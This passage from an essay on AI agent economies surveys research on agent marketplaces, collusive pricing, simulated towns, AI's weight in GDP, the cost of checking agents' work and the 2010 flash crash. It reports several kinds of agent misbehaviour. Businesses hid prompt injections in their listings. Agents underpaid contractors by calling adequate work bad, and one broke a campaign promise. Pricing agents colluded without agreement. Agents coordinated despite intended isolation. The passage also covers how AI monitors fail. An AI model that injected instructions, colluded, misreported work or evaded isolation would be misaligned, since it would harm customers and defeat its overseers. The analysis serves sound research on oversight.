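People hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Anthropic also showed them their results from all four copies of the market and asked them to rank these. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three, but with so few people the survey could easily have missed a real preference. In an ordinary market they would have had even less information, because nobody would have shown them what a better agent had achieved.

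The choice of model mattered more than the instructions people gave their agents. Some employees told their agents to be friendly and others told them to start low and bargain hard, but the tough agents did not sell more often, get detectably higher prices when selling or pay less when buying. A person with a weak agent may therefore be unable to make up for it with instructions.

A completed deal could also be a poor one. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had judged his tastes correctly, but ten minutes of conversation had not covered what he owned.

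The volunteers were colleagues at an AI company, which supplied their budgets, and they had to meet in person to swap the goods. They had little reason to set up an agent that cheated. A market of strangers would test the agents harder, and the gap between strong and weak agents could be larger there.

### A platform that paid by other rules

AITRAP, a public platform that opened in October 2026, had more complicated rules than the staff marketplace. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, found that it did not pay agents as it had announced. Its 22 agents, each running on a different language model, earn credits by adding steps to chains of reasoning that other agents can then extend. On 21 October the platform announced a tenfold reward for extending a chain that was already at least four steps deep.

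In practice the code paid a bonus of 180 credits, and only under four conditions meant to stop agents from farming it, such as a rule that an agent could not earn the bonus by extending its own step. In the platform's largest problem, 354 extensions met all four conditions, but only 36 earned the bonus. The code turned out to withhold it until yet another agent had built on the extension. Of the 53 extensions that were built on, 36 earned the bonus, while none of the other 301 did. Lei and Lei could not explain why the remaining 17 of the 53 earned nothing.

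An agent that believed the announcement would have expected about 200 credits for a qualifying extension. The average across the 354 was 18 credits. Such a gap would be hard to find in a simulation, where the people who write the rules also know what the code does. In a real agent economy, different teams may write the public rulebook and the payment software, and change them at different times.

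AITRAP is weak evidence about trade, however. Its credits are closer to points than to money, and the main data cover nine days. The first author built and runs the platform. The four most active agents' share of the platform's activity score fell from 97.2% to 49.4% in that period, but the operator changed the taxes and the rewards within two days, so we can't tell from the data which change mattered, if either did.

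### Ordering a meal from 300 restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a larger market with invented customers and businesses. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave each customer an assistant that could search for a restaurant or a building contractor, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Other agents replied on behalf of the businesses. The larger version of this market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

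The score for each purchase was its value to the customer minus the price. A complete order was worth twice the average price of its contents, and an order missing anything the customer had asked for was worth nothing. If a customer wants dishes that usually cost $20 and a table outdoors, for example, a complete order is worth $40, so paying $18 for it leaves the customer $22 better off. Paying $18 at a restaurant without outdoor tables leaves the customer $18 worse off.

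When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible score. When the assistants had to search for themselves, the commercial models still did better than a rule that simply chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Talking to the businesses' agents evidently helped them learn details missing from the listings.

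When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses however long the list was, although one attraction of agents is that they could compare hundreds of sellers when a person would give up after five.

Assistants also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, which typically gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then compete on response speed instead of price or quality. Whether the test supports this warning depends on what the later offers contained. In a companion test of whether list order mattered, the three businesses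 were identical. If the offers in this test were equally alike, customers lost nothing when their assistants took the first one. The poor results with long lists are better evidence that choosing too quickly harms customers.

Some of the businesses lied, claiming a Michelin listing, inventing thousands of happy customers or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in their descriptions that looked like a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. In the staff marketplace, a weak agent cost its owner two or three dollars on a deal, but an agent dealing with dishonest sellers could lose the whole payment.

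These were models from 2025, and newer ones may well resist such tricks better. The market was also static. Customers never came back, so a restaurant that lied lost no repeat business, and sellers couldn't learn which tricks worked. Leaving out sellers' learning may matter as much as leaving out repeat customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learn strategies that together exploit shopping agents' biases at customers' expense.

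### Agents that hire agents

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a labour market where agents deal with each other repeatedly and remember past dealings. It has 25 agents, five running on each of five mostly small models, and each agent has one of five skills, such as data science or coding. In every round the agents receive tasks that they are not allowed to do themselves. They invite sealed bids, choose a contractor, inspect the finished work and decide how much to pay. Every six rounds the system removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

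The contractor is guaranteed only half its bid. If it bids $10, the agent that hired it must pay $5 but can keep the other $5 by claiming that good work was bad. The only penalty is that future contractors can see the hiring agent's payment record.

When agents traded with one another, the surplus per completed task (the value of the work minus the cost of the computing) was 1.58 times as high as when they did all their own work. An agent can hire another with the right skill, and a contractor that finds a cheaper way to do the job keeps the difference. But the researchers set the value of each task at about five times what it normally costs to do, and higher for difficult tasks, which left plenty of profit to share. The results might be quite different in a market with thin margins.

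Contractors received less than the agreed price for about 14% of adequate work. Some of this may have been honest error, because agents could recognise excellent work and obvious failures but were poor judges of anything in between. Over time, agents increasingly formed pairs that hired each other, and those with a record of paying in full tended to finish richer (a correlation of 0.44). This is what one would expect if agents benefited from a good reputation, although richer agents can also more easily afford to pay in full.

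Instructions to be honest or collaborative did not reliably reduce underpayment. When agents were told which company's model the other side was running on, they began to trade mainly with others on the same kind of model, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves, intended to make them accountable, might therefore split a market into groups.

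The cost of bargaining is a problem for any forecast that agents will make countless tiny trades. Writing bids, choosing among them and judging the results all use computing power, and Liu and colleagues found that a contract for a single task could not cover that cost, so they had to bundle ten similar tasks into each contract. A two-cent purchase of data over x402 avoids the problem because the price is fixed. Cheap agents may end up making small purchases at listed prices, much as people do.

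### How sellers reach high prices without agreeing to

In Diagon, agents have a reason to pay what they owe because they may trade again. The same prospect can keep prices high when the agents are competing sellers. In algorithmic collusion, separate pricing programs learn to charge more than the competitive price. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates this idea to about 2015.

The experimental market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows why this can happen. Four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. At the competitive price of 1.33, each earns 0.08 per period, and no seller can gain by changing only its own price. If all four charge 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns 0.20. If one of them then cuts its price to 1.50, it takes most of the customers and earns 0.34, while the others' earnings fall to 0.08 each.

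Suppose the other three respond to any cut by charging 1.33 from then on, so that everyone earns 0.08 in every later period. The seller's total profit then depends on how long the market lasts:

| Periods | Hold the price at 2.05 | Cut to 1.50 in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.06 |

Cutting is better over one or two periods and worse over three or more. If the market has no fixed end, let δ be the value a seller places on one unit of profit in the next period compared with one unit now. Holding the price is worthwhile when

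0.20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ / (1 − δ),

which means δ must be at least 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. A seller that cares about next week's profit even 60% as much as this week's will leave the price alone. The sellers do not have to talk to each other, as long as each one expects a cut to provoke the rest.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pairs of simple pricing programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price leads to, now and later, given what the sellers charged before. It tries prices at random at first and gradually settles on those with the best estimates. The programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Other researchers have argued that some such results arise only because the programs stop experimenting too soon.

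In 2024 Fish and colleagues put agents running on GPT-4 into the same two-seller market and told them in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The agents also reached high prices, much faster than Q-learning programs usually do. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous collusion, because no person designed the agents to collude. The agents often mentioned the danger of a price war in their written plans, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

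All the sellers in both experiments were alike, but real competitors differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of difference with DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to data on its rival's past prices. Adding a third seller raised the excess to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five.

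Those figures suggest that ordinary variety and a handful of competitors would keep prices down, but Lee's results are less comforting. Four sellers running on Claude Haiku 4.5 together captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned above the competitive level. The figure was 72% for a small Gemini model and 24% for a small DeepSeek model. With GPT-5 nano, prices drifted above even the monopoly price, so the sellers earned less than they would have under competition while their customers paid much more.

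Lee then mixed the models. A market with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model achieved alone, while a market with one seller on each of the four models captured 2%. Neither difference from the single-model markets is statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The safest reading is that mixing models does not by itself guarantee high or low profits, and that which models are in the market matters more.

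Strong and weak bargainers also appeared in these mixed markets. Gemini sellers started at the highest price and kept market prices high, but they earned less than the DeepSeek and Claude sellers, which priced a few cents below them. A regulator that fined whoever raised the price would miss the sellers that gained the most. All four models were the cheapest their makers offered and ran with reasoning set as low as possible, so larger models might behave differently.

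The same model can also behave well or badly depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one takes every sale. Most older learning algorithms ended near the competitive price in that market. Language-model agents could keep prices high when they chose a new price every period from the full record of past prices, including the rival's. They moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated the spread of prices they drew from. Inspecting the model and its instructions would not reveal this difference.

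Laboratory markets lack some of the restraints on prices found in real markets, such as new sellers entering and customers complaining to regulators. The best field evidence concerns older software. As Lee recounts, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one did. This suggests that the algorithms weakened competition rather than simply predicting demand better. No comparable data exist for language-model agents, which firms have only recently begun to use for pricing. Competition law may not help much, because it generally requires an agreement, which sellers like these never make.

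### Would trade arise without a market?

In all these simulations, researchers gave the agents a market with roles and goods already in place. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) asked whether agents would start trading if nobody set up a market. Each of six identical agents starts with 38 units of energy, loses 3 a day, uses 0.08 for every call to its language model, and drops out when its energy reaches zero. Each day there are three computer-security puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents can send messages, vote and give each other energy, but have no instructions about how to deal with one another.

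In a single run of a version without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and transferred no energy. They used up a separate quota of model calls while they still had energy, so perhaps none of them needed help.

Once the agents had work to do, they began transferring energy to one another. They made 86 transfers over 12 runs, although two of the runs had none. The average transfer was only 1.6 units, and 32 of the transfers gave an agent that was short of the next day's charge enough to cover it. The agents also made loans. Much of this looks more like mutual aid than commerce. It was also a small part of the economy, since the transfers came to 135 units while the puzzles brought in 944.

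In half of these runs, the agents elected a leader who decided which of them could work on the puzzles. That power made the agents more unequal than in runs where the leader was a figurehead, but there were fewer days when nobody was assigned to work. Some candidates offered access to puzzles in return for votes. One promised a supporter a place but gave the places to others after winning, and later admitted breaking its promise.

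In four further runs, agents could run out of energy without consequences. They made one transfer to support each other, compared with 41 in the matched runs where running out had consequences, but they still competed for puzzles whenever work was scarce.

Thinking used a lot of energy in this world too. The agents in the 12 runs made 18,349 model calls, which at 0.08 units each would have used about 1,470 units of energy, more than one and a half times what they earned. They relied largely on their starting energy. The deficit reflects the settings chosen for these runs and is not a general law, since the balance would change if calls used less energy or the puzzles were easier. But an agent economy has to earn more than its agents use in deliberating, which is not guaranteed.

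### A town where the money stopped

Besides completing transactions, an economy has to draw workers and suppliers to where customers want them. Normally this happens because prices and wages rise with demand. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested whether agents would signal demand through prices and wages in this way. They simulated the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses, and tracked every rupee. Agents worked shifts, bought food and talked, and some owned businesses where they could set prices and wages.

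The researchers compared two-week runs in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average with runs in which six arrived every hour. With twelve times as many tourists, businesses took in 4.62 times as much revenue. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and each of those earned about three times as much.

Almost none of this reached the workers. Total wages rose by 3%, which could have been due to chance, so the workers' share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices, whether the town was quiet or full, and they rarely tried to. In a typical run, agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in 28,000 actions.

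Residents also spent little of the money they received directly. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had 96.7% of it 13 simulated days later. The agents spent 3% or 4% of the windfall, compared with the 20% to 50% that people typically spend. An economy of such agents would respond poorly to a slump, because giving them money would create little new demand.

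It is doubtful how far these results apply to AI agents in general. Many human restaurants would not reprint their menus or renegotiate wages within two weeks either, and the researchers concede that they partly built the sticky prices into the simulation. When they replaced the main model, a mid-sized open one from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an open model from OpenAI, every outcome they compared changed, and median wealth fell by 23%. The ranking of agents by wealth barely changed over two weeks, but it changed considerably in the few runs that lasted 12 or 26 weeks. The researchers also did not test the simplest remedy, reminding owners that they could raise wages.

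Real workers in a full restaurant would ask for more money or leave for the one next door, and an owner who never adjusted prices might eventually lose the business to someone who did. The town had little of that pressure. The weak version of the scenario doesn't need it, because people and ordinary firms still set most prices and wages while assistants haggle over flats and bicycles. In Alexander's version, no people are left to set them. His steel firm would have to notice that orders had multiplied, charge more and expand, and its suppliers would have to respond in turn. Pokhara's simulated café owners could have changed their prices with a single command, but nearly all of them didn't.

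## Could people see what the agents do, and stop it?

Researchers could follow every rupee in a simulated Pokhara because they had built the simulation. Nobody can do that in a real economy. The public may not notice what agents do, principals may not review it, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct it later. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other two.

### An industry that hardly shows in GDP

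In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated how much AI the United States produces and asked why so little of it shows up in US GDP. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at Anthropic, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

The economists imagine all the country's AI data centres and laboratories on an island, which imports electricity and human labour and sells AI services to the mainland. The island's "AI GDP" is the value of those services and of the new models it trains, minus the value of the imports. To estimate it, they used data centres' electricity use to work out how many hours each type of chip ran, then multiplied those hours by its hourly rental price. There is little public data on how companies divide their chips between developing models and running them, so they assumed an equal split.

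| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| AI GDP in current dollars | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP adjusted for quality (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

Spending on AI services grew by about 145% a year, while their quality-adjusted output grew by about 2,600% because prices fell. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance and found that its price per token fell by about 97% a year. Models also give longer answers than they used to, so the price of a given quality of output fell by less, 94% a year. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much as it had a year earlier. Spending also rose nearly two and a half times, which makes the output of AI services about 39 times as large.

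This hardly shows up in GDP, partly because the industry is still small. In 2025 it was about the size of the US passenger airlines, or less than 1% of the economy. Free chatbots bring in no revenue to count, and most AI services are inputs to something else. If a law firm uses a model to draft contracts, GDP counts the legal advice the firm sells. Statistical agencies spread AI activity across categories such as software and data processing. They also treat even a 20% or 30% annual fall in quality-adjusted prices as exceptional.

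If all the improvement in quality had passed straight into final goods, US growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey offer this as an upper bound and do not claim that the missing output is large enough today to change the headline figures much. They also concede that benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to economic value. For example, a firm that pays a sixteenth of last year's price for the same answers is better off, but by less than a factor of 16.

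They worry more about what comes later. AI services are getting cheaper because each model competes with the one before. If models begin to compete with human workers on price instead, prices may stop falling, and growth that GDP had hardly shown could suddenly appear in it. A finance ministry that relied on conventional data would be unprepared. In a companion policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), the two economists recommend "satellite accounts", separate tables that would track AI alongside GDP. The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules already lists AI as a distinct asset, although Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, find that it remains difficult to value.

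Clark, in *Import AI 459*, compares the situation to the film *Jaws*, in which the audience knows about the shark and the swimmers do not. The comparison holds only for what the public notices. Specialists who look can see the growth, as Korinek and McKelvey did using electricity projections, chip data and published prices. But they measured computing rather than trade, so a pupil's homework question adds to AI GDP in the same way as two agents bargaining over a holiday flat. The AI industry could therefore grow at this rate with almost no agent economy inside it, which is roughly what the payment data suggest.

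### Ten minutes to check an hour's work

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check what an agent produces in an hour. One person can then keep up with six agents, and checking a hundred agents would take 17 people doing nothing else.

Cheaper agents would not make checked work much cheaper. Suppose an agent costs $5 an hour, and a checker who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each hour of its output. Each hour of checked output then costs $15, of which $10 is checking. If the agent's price fell by 90%, the total would fall by only 30%, to $10.50, and checking would make up 95% of it.

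Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this problem. They point out that a manager who can judge one agent's work perfectly well will still run out of hours with a hundred. Their model compares two costs for every task:

- The cost of automating it is i / K, where i is the difficulty of the task and K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge.
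- The cost of verifying it is w × t / S, where w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes to become clear whether the work was good, and S is the checker's experience.

A firm automates a task when an agent is cheaper than a worker, and checks the result when verification costs less than a budget, B. Doubling K halves the cost of automation for every task, but nothing comparable lowers the cost of verification. The wait until the outcome is known, t, may be a few milliseconds for a program that fails to run, but years for an investment in a new company. The formula counts the whole wait as a cost, although the checker does other things in the meantime. The economists justify this by saying that somebody remains liable until the outcome is known, so for slow tasks their "cost of verifying" is mainly a price for carrying risk.

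From these costs, Catalini and colleagues derive the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people and the share that people can afford to check. They call the difference the measurability gap. Suppose agents can do 60% of tasks more cheaply, people can afford to check 50%, and 40% are in both groups. The gap is then ten percentage points, but the tasks that agents do and people cannot afford to check make up 20% of all tasks, or a third of everything agents do. The gap is smaller because, as they acknowledge, it is a net figure, and tasks that people can check but agents cannot yet do reduce it.

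Unchecked work does harm only if it is bad. Catalini and colleagues estimate the harm as

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where τ is the degree to which agents do what people want, s is the share of their work that people can check, and L is the total amount of agent work. With τ at 0.95 and a third of the work unchecked, about 1.7% of it is both unwanted and undetected. Now suppose that agents improve until they can do 90% of tasks, people can check half of that work, and there is ten times as much of it. The harm rises 15-fold, although the agents are no worse than before.

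Such work may look good for a long time. One of the economists' examples is a tutoring system that raises students' satisfaction by giving them the answers.

In the model, τ also falls as the measurability gap widens, because agents drift towards whatever people can measure, and rises with the time people spend on supervision. When the two effects balance, τ depends only on the ratio of the gap to that time. If the gap doubles, people must therefore spend twice as long on supervision to keep τ the same.

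People may also get worse at checking the agents' work. They learn to check by doing the work themselves, and agents take over the junior jobs where people used to learn. Each correction by a senior expert also becomes training data for the next model. Catalini and colleagues think simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

The theory fits the early spread of AI, since the first popular products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. But Catalini and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities from data, and part of their conclusion follows from a definition. When a machine learns to check something, as proof checkers have in mathematics, they count that checking as automated work. Human verification then includes only the checking that remains difficult, so it is bound to look scarce. How much will remain is an open question.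 Clark enjoyed the paper but suspected that parts of the economic theory were there mostly for show, and that an AI system might have written some of them.

Firms also do not have to check everything. A person who checks a random 6% of the work of 100 agents has a 94% chance of missing any particular bad job, but if the same fault occurs in 50 jobs, she has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling therefore works well for finding repeated faults, such as an agent giving too many discounts, but it will probably miss a single ruinous payment.

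### More records than anyone can read

Agents leave far more records than people do. A firm can store every message its agents send and log every tool they use, whereas two purchasing managers can reach an agreement over lunch that nobody writes down. An economy run by agents might therefore be easier to investigate than the present one. This is a serious objection to the most pessimistic reading of "unseen", that nobody could work out what had happened.

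Investigators can read the agents' messages only if firms store them, and some records will be incomplete. Even so, an investigator with the messages would start with much more evidence than a detective who has to rely on the memories of people with something to hide.

Records can also reveal behaviour that nobody had planned for. An inquiry by staff of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

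But a record does not provide oversight if nobody can read it in time to step in. It may still help a victim win compensation, and the prospect of an investigation may make firms more careful. The delay matters little if an agent is slowly overspending on office supplies, but it matters a great deal if losses spread within minutes. Financial markets have already faced this problem, in an event with excellent records.

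### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, traders in US markets were already nervous about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began using a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) recounts, from the official investigation, that the program set its sales target at 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

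Under that rule, the program could try to sell faster even when there were no new buyers. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600.

High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth. These firms use programs that trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. They bought many of the fund's contracts at first, then tried to sell them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

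By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Outstanding offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than a fifth of the whole fall, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange.

The drop set off an automatic safeguard that stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back, and the price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. In a statement that October, CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses.

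The pause did not cover individual shares, and many of them continued to fall. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Regulators took nearly five months to explain those 36 minutes, although they had records of the account behind every E-mini trade and the second it took place. In their report, they blamed the fund's program, the algorithms that reacted to it and some obscure order-placing practices. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

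Kirilenko and colleagues find that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. As buyers became scarce, these firms sold to the last buyers at the best price before slower traders could, which pushed the price down further. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*, point instead to the links between markets. Traders normally keep the price of a share the same on every exchange by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen found that prices had stopped matching just before the crash. They told INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that the shares whose prices stopped matching first were also the first to crash, evidence they call "suggestive".

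Nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao later admitted to the CFTC that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), which reported his sentence of a year's home detention, said only that his orders "may have contributed" to the crash.

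### When every agent does its job

Apart from any spoofing, the crash did not require a program to malfunction or a trader to break the rules. The fund's program sold as instructed, and the fast traders' programs sold contracts that were losing value. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how unrelated algorithms in different parts of the market can set off a cascade that affects the whole market. Testing each program by itself would not have found the problem.

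Researchers have seen small versions of this. In *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment that Clark describes in *Import AI 447*, 20 researchers spent a couple of weeks trying to confuse AI agents. One researcher asked two agents each to post a message whenever the other did. The agents kept posting for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Both had followed their instructions exactly. The loop wasted little only because the messages didn't trigger any orders or payments.

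Small changes can also cascade through ordinary trade. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a manufacturer each have an agent instructed to keep stock equal to twice the latest week's orders. Customers have been buying 100 units a week and begin to buy 110. The shop's agent orders 130 units, 110 to replace what it sold and 20 to raise its stock from 200 to 220. The wholesaler's agent sees orders jump from 100 to 130 and applies the same rule, so the increase grows at each step up the chain.

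| Units | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop's agent orders | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Wholesaler's agent orders | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| Manufacturer's agent orders | 100 | 370 | 0 |

The company that makes the parts sees its orders nearly quadruple and then disappear because customers bought 10% more. Human managers have long caused such swings, known as the bullwhip effect. Agents that reorder every hour could cause one before anybody looked at the figures. If every agent could see the shop's sales and planned its stock around them, the manufacturer's agent would order 170 units in the first week instead of 370.

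Agents differ from the programs of 2010 in ways that should make crashes less likely. A language model may take seconds or minutes to write an offer, and physical goods take days to arrive, so people have more time to react. Agents that buy data at a listed price of two cents have no falling price to react to. An agent might also recognise that a cent is an absurd price for a good company's shares, whereas the fund's program took no account of price. But agents that run on the same model might all reach the same wrong conclusion at once.

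Recovery could be harder, however. A share that sold for a cent was still a share in the same company, so buyers soon returned. Kirilenko and colleagues think that flash crashes probably do little harm to the market's ability to direct money where it is useful. But if a factory has already made 370 units, a correction the following week cannot undo that. There is also no single exchange that could stop agents bargaining across thousands of websites, as there was for the E-mini.

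Some failures develop too slowly for a brief pause to help. Catalini and colleagues mention Zillow, a US property company whose pricing algorithm consistently overvalued homes until its house-buying business collapsed in 2021. Someone there needed to notice that the prices were wrong, and a five-second halt in purchases would not have helped them do so.

### What the remedies would cost

Registering every agent to an accountable person or firm would mainly help investigators and victims. It would do little to stop harm that happens quickly. In the 2010 flash crash, regulators already had the account behind each E-mini futures trade, and prices fell anyway. The people and firms behind the agents would also lose some privacy, and a shop that knew whose agent it was dealing with could charge a richer customer more or turn a rival's agent away. Identification could also split the market into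 groups, as it did in Diagon, a simulated labour market. A register could avoid that by revealing who is responsible for an agent to a court but not to other traders.

**Spending limits.** Limits on individual agents do not prevent a surge of spending across the market. If 10,000 agents may each spend $200, together they can put $2 million into the same product within a minute. The kind of limit also matters. The fund's program in 2010 capped its share of trading but set no minimum price. A minimum would have stopped it from selling as buyers withdrew, but would have left the fund exposed to the fall it was trying to insure against.

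Catalini and colleagues would limit the number of agents instead. In their model, the permitted amount of agent work is the harm that society will tolerate divided by (1 − τ) × (1 − s), where τ is how far agents do what people want and s is the share of their work that people check. If society tolerates harm equal to the work of ten agents and τ is 0.95, it can allow 600 agents when a third of the work is unchecked, but only 400 when half is. An advantage of this rule is that better checking allows more agents. But a regulator would need to know τ, and nobody can measure it for the work that people don't check.

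**Pauses.** A five-second delay does no harm to someone buying trainers. Frequent or hours-long pauses do more harm when people are waiting for a hotel room or a delivery of medicine. Kirilenko and colleagues would follow each pause with an auction, so that buyers and sellers return together and the fastest trader gains nothing by being first.

Pausing everything that is connected is harder. US stock exchanges share rules for halting trading on all of them at once, which they used four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Agent markets have no such shared rules. The companies that handle x402 payments could delay them, but an agent could switch to a company that didn't. For a pause to work, rival firms would have to agree in advance on who could order it, and give that person or body a good deal of power over their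 business.

**Partly sealed markets.** Restricting the flow of money between an agent market and the rest of the economy gives people time to respond to a problem. Suppose a market's operator let agents exchange a total of no more than $1 million a day between their own currency and dollars. A panic inside the market could then drain only $1 million a day from outside it, and somebody could close the exchange. The limit would not protect people who already held the currency. It would also delay honest users, such as a holidaymaker whose agent had earned 80 units for giving up a flat and who wanted to spend them on a train ticket. Firms would be tempted to move to a market without such a limit.

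A monitoring agent can read records as fast as other agents write them. Suppose agents complete 1,000 jobs, 20 of them bad, and the monitor flags 50 jobs, including 18 of the bad ones. A person then has 50 jobs to check, and only two bad ones get through. But if the monitor shares the misunderstanding that caused half of the bad jobs, it will miss those ten and perhaps one more. Eleven then get through, and the person can't tell this from the list of flagged jobs.

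Catalini and colleagues regard using AI to check AI agents as the most tempting shortcut in their economic model. As computing gets cheaper, so does checking, and firms report that people or machines have verified more and more of the work. But the agents drift faster than before because the AI checking them shares their blind spots. How much faster they drift is assumed in the model, not a finding. A monitor from a different company may share fewer of the agents' mistakes, though different AI models often make the same ones. A simple program that compares a payment with a signed limit shares none of them.

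Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, whose work Clark summarises in *Import AI 459*, see further difficulties when AI systems do research on AI safety. Training rewards models for winning people's approval, so their mistakes may look convincing. The mistakes are also unlike human ones, and people may be unable to follow the models' arguments. People checking Clark's translation agents would face the same difficulties, because someone who cannot read the original messages cannot easily tell whether a fluent translation is accurate.

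The institute's researchers suggest measuring how well such supervision works. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of other agents. A firm could test its monitors the same way, by planting forged invoices in its purchasing records and counting how many they catch. It would have to pay people to keep inventing new forgeries, since a monitor that had learned the old ones would pass the test without being any better at spotting new ones.

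## Do the tasks that agents cannot do keep people in work?

The main economic argument for augmentation is that much human work will remain in the tasks that agents do badly. For example, a person who invents forged invoices to test a firm's monitors has a job only because the firm uses agents. Suppose a process takes ten days, and agents make eight of them instant but don't speed up the bottleneck task, which takes the other two. The process now runs five times as fast, and it can't go any faster however good the agents become at their part. In general, if agents eliminate a share s of the time, the whole process speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

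In software, the limit may be much lower than five. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggests in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is working out what customers need, then testing, installing and maintaining the result. If agents wrote and debugged all the code instantly and nothing else changed, a project would go 1.5 times as fast.

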